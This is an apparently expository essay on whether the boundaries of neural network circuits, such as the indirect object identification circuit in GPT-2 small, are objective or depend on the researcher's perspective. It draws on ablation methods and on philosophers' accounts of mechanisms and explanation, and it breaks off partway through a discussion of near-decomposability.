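# Realism and perspectivalism about the boundaries of neural network circuits

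## What a circuit is and where its boundary could lie

A neural network circuit is a small part of a trained network that researchers consider responsible for one of the network's behaviours, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers try to reverse-engineer what a network has learned. They typically identify a few dozen components out of a few hundred, or a few hundred connections out of tens of thousands, and describe what each one contributes.

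Such a result draws a boundary between the circuit and the rest of the network. Realists take this boundary to be a fact about the network, which a researcher can find or miss. Perspectivalists hold that it depends partly on the researcher's question, method and tolerance for error. The disagreement matters in practice because a claim such as "this circuit produces the behaviour, and nothing else does" is only as firm as the boundary it relies on.

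### A transformer as a graph

Most recent circuit research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The network's components all read from this list and add their output back to it. These components are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads move information between token positions, and each head computes how strongly one position should draw on the earlier ones. MLP blocks transform the information at a single position. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

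GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers, each with one MLP block and 12 attention heads, for 144 heads in all. It is tiny by present standards, which is much of the reason researchers study it.

Since every component adds to the same stream, the input to any component is the sum of all the outputs before it. Researchers therefore draw the network as a graph in which the components are nodes and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give GPT-2 small 32,491 edges, and Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, shows where the number comes from. Number the layers *b* = 0 to 11. The heads in layer *b* can read from 1 + 13*b* sources, namely the initial encoding of the text plus the 13 components of each earlier layer. Each of the 12 heads has three separate inputs, the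 query, key and value (query and key determine where the head looks, the value what it copies), which makes 36 readers per layer. The layer's MLP reads from the same sources and also from the 12 heads beside it. The output reads from all 157 sources. The total is

$$\sum_{b=0}^{11} 36(1+13b) + \sum_{b=0}^{11} (13+13b) + 157 = 31{,}320 + 1{,}014 + 157 = 32{,}491.$$

Other researchers count differently. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives the same model 2,041 edges, which is what the sum above yields if each attention layer counts as one reader instead of 36. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at every token position. The average graph then has about 593,000 edges for one common type of prompt, and the number changes with the prompt's length. All of these graphs are legitimate, since the network does the same arithmetic under each. But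 a circuit is a subset of some graph, so a researcher has to choose how finely to divide the network before there is a circuit to find.

### Removing parts and copying them across

To learn what a component does, researchers interfere with it and observe the model's output. Ablation removes the component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, with its average over some set of texts, or with its activation on a different text (resampling). The choice matters because later components may rely on the average value as a constant, and replacing it with zero would then disrupt more than the researcher intended to test.

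Activation patching is more selective. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the network. The clean run uses the original prompt. The corrupt run uses an altered prompt that lacks the information relevant to the behaviour. The patched run repeats one of these but replaces one component's activation with its value from the other, leaving the rest of the network to compute normally. Putting the corrupt value into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary, and putting the clean value into a corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient. The same procedure works on single edges. According to Hanna and colleagues, researchers commonly set a threshold τ and include an edge in the circuit if patching it changes the output by more than τ.

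In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) give three criteria for judging a circuit. Here *M* is the whole network, *C* is the circuit, and *F* is average performance on the task. Running *C* means running *M* with everything outside *C* ablated.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's performance matches the full network's, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small. Later work often rescales this measure. Hanna and colleagues, for example, assign 1 to a circuit that matches the full network and 0 to one that does no better than the network does on corrupted prompts.

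A faithful circuit can still omit part of the mechanism. Suppose a network contains two identical pathways, either of which suffices for the task. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. Completeness is meant to detect this omission. It requires the circuit and the network to behave alike when the researcher knocks out the same set of nodes *K* from both, so |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| should be small for every subset *K* of *C*. The one-pathway circuit fails this test because knocking out its pathway leaves it with nothing, while the network still performs the task through the other pathway.

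Minimality is meant to keep unnecessary nodes out of the circuit. For each node *v* in the circuit, there should be some set *K* such that removing *v* after removing *K* makes a substantial difference to performance. All three definitions depend on what counts as "small" or "substantial", but none gives a numerical threshold.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues developed these criteria in 2022 for their attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model end to end. To their knowledge, it was the largest such attempt at the time. The behaviour they studied is still the field's standard example, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, calls it the most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature.

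The behaviour is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". The researchers generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the indirect object (Mary) minus that of the subject (John). Across 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. A simple procedure can solve the task by listing the names so far, removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

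To find the parts that carry it out, they worked backwards from the output using path patching, their refinement of activation patching. Path patching replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes to chosen receivers. This separates the head's direct effect on the logits, for example, from effects that pass through other heads. When they patched the direct routes to the logits, they found three heads in the late layers that raised the logit difference and two that lowered it. The three that raised it attended mostly to the indirect object. To check that these three copy names in general, the researchers computed how often each head would put a name among the five top-scoring tokens if it attended perfectly to that name. All three scored above 95 per cent, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

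Patching the routes into these heads' queries showed that they attend to Mary and not to John because four earlier heads suppress attention to the repeated name. Those four get their information from heads that detect the repetition, some of which depend on heads in still earlier layers. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal that a name has already occurred |
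| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the name to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to signal the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated subject |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
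| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

When all heads outside the circuit were ablated, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's, so it kept 87 per cent of the performance. It did less well on completeness. Knocking out random sets of heads or whole groups produced small gaps between circuit and model, but a greedy search for damaging combinations found sets that produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The researchers reported this themselves, and said that these sets mixed heads from several groups in ways they could not interpret.

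### What put the edge where it is

The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small depends on several decisions, the largest of which was to leave out the MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads because only heads move information between token positions, which the task plainly requires. When they ablated any single MLP after the first layer, it did little harm. Ablating all of these MLPs together took the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name. The MLPs therefore matter, but the circuit excludes them because the investigation was about heads. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how the same model picks a plausible end year for a war. They counted all 144 heads and 12 MLPs as candidates, and MLPs ended up at the centre of their circuit.

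Listing the edges of that second circuit required a further judgement. Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted such a list as a reference for testing their search algorithm. The original description included all the connections from earlier layers into the queries of certain heads, which alone would have made up more than half the edges. Of these, they kept only the connections from early MLPs as a compromise, which gave them a list of 262 edges.

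A cut-off determined the eight backup heads in the IOI circuit. According to the appendix, the researchers "arbitrarily chose" to keep heads that had an effect above 2 per cent and belonged to no other group, and the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. This is a fair defence of the choice, but it also means that we cannot use the circuit's behaviour to decide which backup heads belong.

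The circuit's boundary also depends on the values that replace the ablated heads' outputs. The researchers averaged over sentences with three different names, so that no name was repeated. Averages over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the information that *some* name occurs twice, which is part of what the circuit computes. They also averaged within each template, so ablated heads still supplied information about the sentence's grammar. A head that contributes only grammatical information therefore counts as outside the circuit, although the model may be unable to complete the sentence without it. This is sensible for studying how the model tells Mary from John, but it would be a poor choice for studying how the model produces a name at all.

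Wang and colleagues also compared their 26-head circuit with a 13-head circuit they call naive, which consists of the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and two heads each from the induction, duplicate token and previous token groups. The naive circuit's gap in faithfulness was 0.1, which they describe as comparable to the full circuit's, though taken at face value it is smaller. The naive circuit was less complete under random and group knockouts, but both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search. The case for 26 heads over 13 therefore depends on valuing completeness and on testing it with random or group knockouts, which are gentler than the greedy search.

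### How much is enough

Two researchers can draw a circuit's boundary differently just because they tolerate different amounts of unrecovered behaviour. Suppose four components contribute 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 of a behaviour, and these contributions simply add up. A researcher who wants the smallest circuit that recovers at least 0.8 of the behaviour takes the two largest components, which give 0.85. A colleague who requires at least 0.9 needs the three largest, which give 0.95. They agree about every measurement but disagree about whether the third component is in the circuit. What could make one of the thresholds right?

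The contributions themselves might determine the boundary. If the shares were 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01, any threshold above 0.60 and up to 0.98 would return the same two components, and it would be natural to say that the researchers had found the boundary in the network rather than chosen it. The original case has no such gap between large and small shares, so the circuit has two components for thresholds between 0.60 and 0.85, three up to 0.95, and four beyond that.

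The researcher's purpose might also set the threshold. Someone who wants to weaken the behaviour may need only the largest component, whereas someone who has to show that no trace of it can survive will want all four. Or the threshold might be a convention. Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits that contain 1 to 2 per cent of the edges and recover at least 85 per cent of the model's performance, but they don't derive these figures from anything in GPT-2 small. A threshold that rests on purpose or convention can be reasonable, but it is hard to describe it as something the researcher discovered.

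The published minimality results for the IOI circuit suggest that the effects of its heads decline gradually, with no natural cutoff. For each of the 26 heads, Wang and colleagues list the circuit's performance with and without that head, after knocking out a suitable set of others. The effects range from about 1 per cent to about 37 per cent of the model's logit difference, and when they are sorted by size, no two neighbours are more than about four percentage points apart. The comparison is rough, because the knocked-out set differs from head to head and the list covers only heads that had already made it into the circuit.

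Real contributions need not add up either. Removing one of the two redundant pathways described earlier changes nothing on its own, so an analyst who scores components one at a time would give both a share of zero.

### From mechanisms in biology to mechanisms in networks

Philosophers of science had been working on a closely related problem for decades before anyone looked for circuits in language models. From the 1990s, a group known as the new mechanists, including William Bechtel, Lindley Darden, Stuart Glennan and Carl Craver, argued that many explanations in biology and neuroscience describe mechanisms, and that older accounts of explanation, which focused on laws and logical form, had missed this. They proposed various definitions of a mechanism, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), many have since adopted a minimal one, due to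 Glennan and others, on which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon.

The definition has four elements. The phenomenon is what the mechanism does, and every mechanism must have one. For example, the mechanism of protein synthesis synthesises proteins. The parts are the things involved, and the activities are what the parts do. Organisation is how the parts and activities are arranged in space, time and causal order. It distinguishes a mechanism from a heap, whose properties are just the sum of those of its members. In the IOI circuit, the phenomenon is the preference for the indirect object, the parts are attention heads, the activities are attending and copying, and the organisation is the order in which one group of heads feeds another.

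According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relevance to the phenomenon determines what is in the mechanism. Craver's mutual manipulability test is one attempt to make relevance exact: a part belongs if changing it changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes the part. In the four-component case, though, all four components are relevant, the smallest at 0.05, so relevance alone would admit all of them. Notions of what counts as a part also differ. Glennan once required that one could, in principle, remove a part from its mechanism and study it elsewhere. Others ask only that a part make an intelligible contribution to the phenomenon, and some look for clusters whose members interact more strongly with each other than with anything outside. The encyclopedia notes that one can fill in the terms of the minimal definition loosely or strictly, depending on one's intellectual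 needs.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, applied this framework to neural networks. They argued that researchers should study complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms, because training, rather than an engineer, gives the components their specialised roles. They recommended strategies from the life sciences. Decomposition breaks a behaviour into sub-functions, localisation assigns each sub-function to a part of the system, and recomposition puts the system back together to test the account.

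Kästner and Crook's main case is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues sorted the neurons in its first five convolutional layers into families according to what they respond to, then traced the connections back towards the input. The circuit involves about 50,000 parameters, and a diagram of the architecture would not have shown it. One of the researchers then set the weights of a network by hand, following the team's description, and this copy responded to test images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, one that a false account would probably have failed. It is good evidence that the named parts can detect curves in the way described, but weaker evidence about where the circuit ends, because a copy could succeed even if the original also relied on parts that the description left out.

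Such research looks for what Kästner and Crook, borrowing a term from Paul Humphreys, call epistemically relevant elements. These are robust patterns that underlie or maintain a system's behaviour and are relevant to an agent's epistemic goals. Because the definition depends on an agent's goals as well as on the network, two people with different goals could apply it correctly to the same network and identify different elements.

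In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza (2026) spells out the correspondence in more detail. In an image classifier, the entities are neurons, filters, layers and circuits, and the activities are operations such as convolution and pooling. Mechanisms nest inside one another, and Rabiza holds that practical considerations and stakeholders' interests determine the lowest level of description. He also considers the objection that networks are not genuine mechanisms. A neural network is a mathematical specification that ordinary hardware runs as matrix operations, with no physical component for each neuron. Craver, however, requires a full mechanistic explanation to include every causally relevant part. Rabiza answers that we can treat networks as functional mechanisms, which are defined by what their components do, and that a description of one is a "mechanism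 sketch" that deliberately omits physical detail.

If that is right, a circuit's boundary has to come from causal relations among abstract parts, since a circuit has nothing like a membrane or a skull to mark it. In a transformer those relations are dense, because every component can read from every earlier one.

### The boundary question

Specifying the phenomenon more exactly can move a circuit's boundary considerably. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 26 IOI heads on prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. Under mean ablation the circuit scored 0.956 for faithfulness, yet it reproduced only 15.2 per cent of the model's errors; on the rest it gave the right name. The researchers then searched for omitted heads and added 63 combinations of head and token position. On 26,000 fresh prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the share of errors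 reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on the model's correct answers dropped by only 0.41 percentage points. The 63 additions are close to superfluous if the phenomenon is that the model names the indirect object, but they matter a great deal if it is which name the model picks, right or wrong.

Some researchers no longer treat a circuit as more than the product of a procedure. Bayat Makou and colleagues use "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and say that the definition intentionally depends on the method. Yet researchers still talk about "the IOI circuit" in the singular.

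In Mahale's notation, a specification, *s*, is one complete set of an analyst's choices. Mahale varies seven of them: the search objective, the ablation, the way of corrupting prompts, the metric, the threshold, the variant of the prompts, and the random seed that decides which prompts are sampled. Mahale keeps the graph fixed at 32,491 edges, but the analyst also chooses how finely the graph divides the network, so that choice belongs in *s* too. Nobody disputes that each specification that yields a circuit yields a particular one, *C*(*s*), which is a subset of the network's edges. The boundary question is whether anything makes one such subset the correct one. The network might already divide into circuits with definite boundaries before anyone has picked a phenomenon to explain. If someone must pick the phenomenon first, the question is whether the network then determines a single circuit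 for it or several different subsets can be equally correct.

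## Two disputes: what an explanation is, and what fixes a boundary

Philosophers of mechanisms have argued for some twenty years over whether explanations are "ontic" or "epistemic". On the ontic view, the mechanism itself explains the phenomenon, even if nobody has ever described it. On the epistemic view, the explanation is a description or model that gives someone understanding. This debate is about what does the explaining, which is a separate question from where a mechanism's boundary lies, and a person could accept either view without having an opinion about the boundary. The two debates are easy to confuse because both contrast what is in the world with what people bring to it.

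### From Hempel's arguments to Salmon's causes

Wesley Salmon drew the distinction in the 1980s while arguing against Carl Hempel's once dominant account, on which an explanation is an argument that derives a statement of the event from laws and particular conditions. *The ontic-epistemic debates of explanation revisited* (Gim, 2023) reviews the counterexamples Salmon used. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the position of the sun and the laws of optics, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. One can predict a storm from a sharp fall in a barometer's reading, but the fall doesn't explain the storm, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. No man who regularly takes contraceptive pills becomes pregnant, so one can validly deduce that a man who regularly takes his wife's pills won't, but the pills aren't the reason.

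Salmon concluded that explanations must exhibit causes. He also credited Alberto Coffa with a stronger thesis, that explanations are objective and exist whether or not anyone discovers them. The counterexamples support the first claim much better than the second. They show that a good explanation of the storm must mention the atmosphere, but someone can accept this and still think the explanation is the statement about the atmosphere, not the atmosphere itself.

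Gim separates the questions of what makes an account explanatory, what kind of thing an explanation is, and what makes one explanation better than another. A philosopher can take the ontic side on one question and the epistemic side on another, which is partly why the debate is hard to follow. Today's mechanists mostly agree with Salmon about causes. Their dispute began over what kind of thing an explanation is.

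### Does the mechanism explain, or the description?

Carl Craver is the ontic view's most explicit defender. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, starts from the ways people use the verb "explain". A teacher explains the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell, to a class. The flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane also explains it, as do a set of equations and, at a stretch, the teacher's mental picture of the process. These are different senses of the word, since it would be absurd to say that the teacher and the ions explain the pulse together. Only the sentence about the ions could be true in a world without minds. Craver thinks we need this sense to say ordinary things, such as that some phenomena have explanations even though they are too complex for anyone ever to understand.

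Usage alone would be weak support for a theory, but Craver has a better argument, based on the standards by which scientists judge explanations. If the teacher told the class that black holes inside the cell produce the pulse, the students might follow the lecture and believe they understood, but they would be wrong, because cells don't produce the pulse that way. Even a true model can fail to explain. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that accurately describe how a membrane's conductance changes with voltage, but they acknowledged that the equations did not show how the membrane does this. To explain that, scientists had to discover the channels in the membrane that open and close. Similarly, if a third neuron drives two neurons that don't influence each other, we can predict the activity of either from the other, but that doesn't explain why either is active. Craver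 argues that to separate good explanations from bad ones, we have to examine the causal structure that a description represents, not just the description.

William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen had given the opposing case in 2005. In a passage that Oleksowicz (2023) quotes at length in *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation*, they argued that someone who offers an incorrect mechanistic explanation still appeals to a mechanism, but not to one that operates in nature, so what figures in the explanation must be a representation. Cory Wright makes the related objection that people explain things to make the world intelligible, and do so by reasoning with models of ions and membranes, an activity in which the ions themselves take no part. Bechtel adds a difficulty about timing. A cell makes a protein using messenger RNA, which usually breaks down soon afterwards. The protein remains, and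 biologists can still explain it after part of the mechanism that produced it has gone.

Oleksowicz makes what seems to be the most damaging point against Craver, that on every account of explanation, the facts determine whether an explanation is correct. A defender of the epistemic view can also reject the black-hole lecture because it misdescribes the cell. Craver's examples therefore show that an explanation's correctness depends on causal structure, but not that the causal structure is itself the explanation. He can still call the causal structure an explanation, since Wright's objection doesn't rule out that usage.

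Some critics give representation a larger role in explanation. Bokulich, in *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016), rejects the ontic view and argues that even the phenomenon enters an explanation only as someone represents it within a research programme. This fits circuit research fairly well. Wang and colleagues, for example, aim to explain an average logit difference, which is one way of representing what GPT-2 small does with names. Here the dispute about explanation comes closest to the one about boundaries, because a different representation of the behaviour may call for a different circuit.

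### What a good explanation must satisfy

Illari (2013) thinks Craver and Bechtel disagree less than they suppose. She sees little to gain from arguing over what the word "explanation" should refer to, and asks instead what constraints a good mechanistic explanation has to meet. It has to describe the entities and activities that produce the phenomenon and how they are organised (the ontic constraint), in a form that scientists can understand, manipulate and communicate (the epistemic constraint).

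An account can easily help us understand something without being accurate, or the reverse. Plato compared the soul to a chariot whose two horses pull in opposite directions, which tells us something about inner conflict although it isn't literally true. A scientist who points across the laboratory and says "it's that thing, there" may have identified the right cause without teaching anyone much. Similarly, a complete list of GPT-2 small's weights leaves out nothing that the network uses in its computation, but it doesn't help a reader understand why the model prefers "Mary".

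Illari reads Craver and Bechtel as already accepting both constraints. Craver grants that ontic structures alone cannot determine how to draw a diagram or organise a lecture. Bechtel does not accept a plausible list of sub-functions as a mechanistic explanation until researchers have mapped each sub-function onto a working part.

She also argues that neither constraint is more fundamental. Craver infers that causal accuracy comes first because a model can lead us to expect a phenomenon without explaining it. But one could equally infer that understanding comes first because a researcher may identify the right causes without giving anyone understanding. Each argument persuades only people who already rank the aims in that order.

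Others have replied that epistemic norms come first. According to Gim, van Eck (2015) argued that researchers must satisfy the norms for identifying a mechanism's causal role before they can use ontic norms to find the factors relevant to it. Sheredos (2016) supported him with two more epistemic norms, generality and systematicity, and claimed that researchers cannot simply add these to the ontic norms and satisfy them all at once. Oleksowicz quotes the reasoning that general and systematic explanations make their scope intelligible and help researchers test them by marking out the cases to which they should apply.

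These replies threaten Illari's proposal to different degrees. Van Eck's priority seems to be mostly one of order, and Craver could accept much of it, since he too thinks that researchers must settle on a phenomenon before they can sort relevant parts from irrelevant ones. Sheredos's priority is harder to accommodate, because it implies that an explanation may have to give up some completeness to become more general. The IOI circuit roughly illustrates this. Its seven groups of heads make a compact account that applies across sentences. The 63 additions that Zhang and colleagues made capture more of the model's errors, but such a long list is presumably harder to turn into an account that a reader can apply to new cases. If so, a researcher has to decide how much of each virtue to give up, and Illari's advice to integrate the two doesn't include a way to decide.

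### Two questions, four positions

None of this determines whether a mechanism's boundary depends on anyone's interests. Two people can agree about what an explanation is and disagree about what fixes a boundary, or the reverse. The table shows the four combinations of views for the IOI circuit and names an author only where a text supports the placement.

| | The boundary holds whatever anyone is interested in | The boundary depends on someone's interests |
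|---|---|---|
| **Ontic view of explanation** | The heads themselves explain why the model prefers "Mary", and the network alone determines which heads those are. *Nearest: Glennan in 2002* | The heads themselves explain it, but which heads count depends on what one wants to explain. *Craver* |
| **Epistemic view of explanation** | Only a description of the heads explains it, and a correct description follows a division that the network already has. *No clear advocate* | Only a description explains it, and the division it follows depends on what one wants to explain. *Bechtel, with some caution* |

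Craver is the clearest case of combining perspectivalism about boundaries with an ontic view of explanation. In *Functions and Mechanisms* (2013), a year before his defence of ontic explanation, he called himself a perspectivalist about both functions and mechanisms, because the behaviour we choose to explain determines which causes belong to its mechanism. In the same chapter he kept Salmon's view that to explain a phenomenon is to show how it fits into the causal structure of the world. He evidently saw no conflict between these views, and there is none, because an observer's interest can select the phenomenon without helping to produce it.

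Bechtel belongs in the right-hand column if the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is right that he gives scientists' interests and cognitive capacities the larger role in decisions about parts and boundaries, and that he is cautious about realism for that reason. He does treat mechanisms as real, and Illari finds that he and Craver agree almost entirely about what mechanisms are and how experiments reveal them. This is compatible with perspectivalism, because a perspectivalist can also regard the parts and their interactions as real.

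Stuart Glennan is a looser fit. Oleksowicz counts him among the defenders of ontic explanation, and in 2002 Glennan described mechanisms as stable arrangements of parts that give whole systems stable dispositions. The encyclopedia suggests that this description may express more confidence in ready-made divisions than Craver has. But in 1996 Glennan had written that one cannot even identify a mechanism without saying what it does, so his view is at most close to the position in that cell.

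The position in the remaining cell has no clear advocate, but it is coherent. Only a map gives a traveller an understanding of an island, but the location of the coastline doesn't depend on the map. Someone could likewise hold that only a circuit diagram gives us an understanding of a circuit, but that the circuit's boundary doesn't depend on the diagram.

Philosophers also argue about boundaries without first settling what an explanation is. In *Mechanism Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* (2020), Dewhurst and Isaac argue, against Craver, that perspectivalism about functions is inconsistent with realism about hierarchies of mechanisms. They reason that we pick out mechanisms partly by attributing functions to them and to their parts, so if functions depend on a perspective, the hierarchy seems to depend on one too. Whether or not the argument succeeds, it has the same force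 for someone who thinks that mechanisms explain as for someone who thinks that descriptions do.

### Which dispute matters for circuits

For circuits, the dispute that matters is the one about boundaries. Suppose a researcher discovers a 27th head that contributes to the IOI behaviour. Defenders of the ontic view will say that the head was always part of the explanation and the published description omitted it, while defenders of the epistemic view will say that the published explanation was incomplete. Both will rely on the same ablations and add the same head to the diagram.

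Suppose two teams publish different circuits for the same behaviour. A boundary realist, who thinks the network itself fixes where a circuit ends, must conclude that at least one team is wrong, and will want more experiments to find out which. A perspectivalist will first ask whether the teams were explaining the same thing, and may decide that both are right.

The debate about explanation has some practical relevance because it concerns what a diagram is for. Illari warns that we often cannot tell whether a feature of an explanation reflects the world, the needs of its users, or both. The small size of published circuits is one such feature. Readers can hardly follow a diagram with many more edges, which may be a good reason to leave edges out, but it is not evidence that the mechanism itself is that small.

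### When "ontic" comes to mean "has objective edges"

Interpretability researchers now use the word "ontic". Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for example, include it in their definition of the field's explanations. Craver's use of the word does not support the conclusion that circuits have objective boundaries, though a reader could easily draw it. His list of possible ontic structures includes laws, symmetries, attractors and relations of statistical relevance, and the idea of a boundary makes little sense for a symmetry.

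Ablating a set of heads can show that they help to cause a behaviour, but it doesn't show that a boundary drawn around them is the correct one. The misreading encourages researchers to go from calling the circuit a real causal structure to treating its boundary as equally real. In the earlier example of four components with unequal shares of a behaviour, all four were real causes, and the boundary still moved with the threshold.

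Thresholds and ablation methods change the circuit, but it doesn't follow that circuits are only stories that researchers tell, since the components have measurable effects under every threshold. Nor would evidence for several equally good circuits refute the ontic view as such, because a defender could say that several overlapping parts of the network each explain the behaviour.

Such evidence would, however, pose a problem for Craver's own version. He holds that an ontic explanation consists in "all and only the relevant features" of the mechanism, which leaves a single set of parts once someone has chosen the phenomenon. That is hard to reconcile with strong perspectivalism, the view that several boundaries can be equally correct even after the question is set. And if relevance comes in degrees, "all" the relevant features of a transformer may include nearly the whole network, since even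 parts with a slight effect on the output would count.

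## The realist view: boundaries belong to the network

Boundary realists can point out that researchers are sometimes wrong about what a circuit contains. A researcher may expect an attention head to matter, ablate it and find that the output stays the same. The researcher's interests did not influence that result, so it seems natural to say that facts about the network determine whether the head belongs to the circuit. To turn this into a theory of boundaries, a realist needs a test for membership that depends only on such facts.

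### Craver's test applied to a name mover

The best-known candidate is mutual manipulability, which Craver proposed in his book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Take a part that lies inside some system. It belongs to the mechanism for one of the system's behaviours if two conditions hold:

1. Some ideal intervention on the part's activity changes the behaviour.
2. Some ideal intervention on the behaviour changes the part's activity.

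Craver took the idea of an ideal intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation. Roughly, such an intervention changes one thing and affects another only through that change. A bottom-up experiment, such as ablation, tests whether a part affects the behaviour of the whole system. In a top-down experiment, researchers activate the whole system and record what the part does.

A researcher can use two experiments to test whether one of the three name mover heads in the IOI circuit is a component of the mechanism. In the bottom-up experiment, she runs GPT-2 small on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and replaces the head's activation with its value from a prompt that repeats no name. The score of "Mary" should fall relative to that of "John". In the top-down experiment, she removes the task by changing the second "John" to "Paul". The head should then stop raising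 the score of "Mary" relative to that of "John". If both results occur, the head is a component of the mechanism.

Requiring both conditions excludes parts that merely keep the system running. If someone's heart stops, they can no longer complete a sentence, but asking them to complete one barely affects their heartbeat. Likewise, ablating a head that supplies only grammatical information might ruin the model's answer, but swapping one name for another should leave that head's activation much the same. This reason for leaving grammatical heads out of the circuit doesn't depend on how Wang and colleagues computed their averages.

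The mutual manipulability test is less helpful for showing that a part is outside the circuit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craver offered it only as a sufficient condition and discussed parts that seem relevant but fail it. The eight backup heads in GPT-2 small may be examples, since ablating one while the regular name movers are working may change very little. A head that passes the test is in the circuit, but a head that fails could be in or out, so the test alone can't settle where the boundary is.

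### Changing the whole changes its parts

The encyclopedia also includes a 2016 objection by Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter. A system's behaviour consists partly of what its parts do, so any intervention on the whole changes some of the parts directly. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it alters several relevant variables at once, and an ideal intervention must not be fat-handed. The top-down condition therefore looks impossible to satisfy.

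In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel summarises the critics' charge that Craver is inconsistent because he uses a theory of causation to explain the relation between part and whole, yet denies that the relation is causal. He has good reason to deny it. We normally expect a cause to be distinct from its effect and to come before it, but a whole is not distinct from its parts and does not come before them. Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini later tried to make use of this problem by arguing that if researchers can never change a phenomenon without also changing certain parts, the best explanation is that those parts constitute it.

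Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, responded by separating what makes a part relevant from how experiments reveal its relevance. They hold that a part is relevant if it lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output, an idea similar to one Harinen (2014) had proposed in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*. On this account, a top-down experiment shows that the input affects the part, and a bottom-up experiment shows that the part affects the output. Both are ordinary causal claims, and neither requires a whole to act on its own parts. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that the new theory preserves the spirit of the old one, which was meant to describe a non-causal relation and to separate constituents from everything else.

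The causal version suits transformers, whatever its merits for brains. A transformer has a definite input and output, and activation patching tests both causal links in one experiment. Copying a head's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another can change the output only if the activation differs between the two runs and a later component uses the difference. So patching can have an effect only at heads that lie causally between the prompt and the answer.

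Every component of GPT-2 small reads from the residual stream and writes to it, so all 32,491 edges of the graph are on some path from input to output. Changing a name in the input probably changes what passes along most of them, at least slightly. A realist could accept that the IOI circuit is that big, but then its boundary would be real only because it encloses nearly everything. To get a smaller circuit without relying on a threshold that someone chose, the realist has to find a difference between strong and weak connections in the network itself.

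### Strong links inside, weak links across

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon described a kind of structure that would support the realist view. A system is nearly decomposable if its elements form clusters, with strong interactions inside each cluster and only weak ones between clusters. On this account, a component's boundary lies where the interactions become weak.

Simon thought that evolved systems would tend to have this structure, and he illustrated why with a story about two watchmakers. Both build watches from 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them. The first builds stable subassemblies of ten parts each. The second builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred at each part, the first finishes a subassembly uninterrupted with probability 0.99¹⁰, or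 about 0.90, while the second finishes a whole watch uninterrupted with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Similarly, an organism built from separable parts can survive damage to one of them, and natural selection can modify one part without wrecking the others.

To look for such clusters in a network, a researcher would first estimate the strength of every edge. One option is to patch the edge from component *u* to component *v* and measure how much *v*'s output changes, averaged over a large and varied sample of text. For a candidate set of components *C*, let *I* be the total strength of the edges inside it and *X* the total strength of the edges that cross its boundary. Its leakage is

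$$\ell(C) = \frac{X}{I+X}.$$

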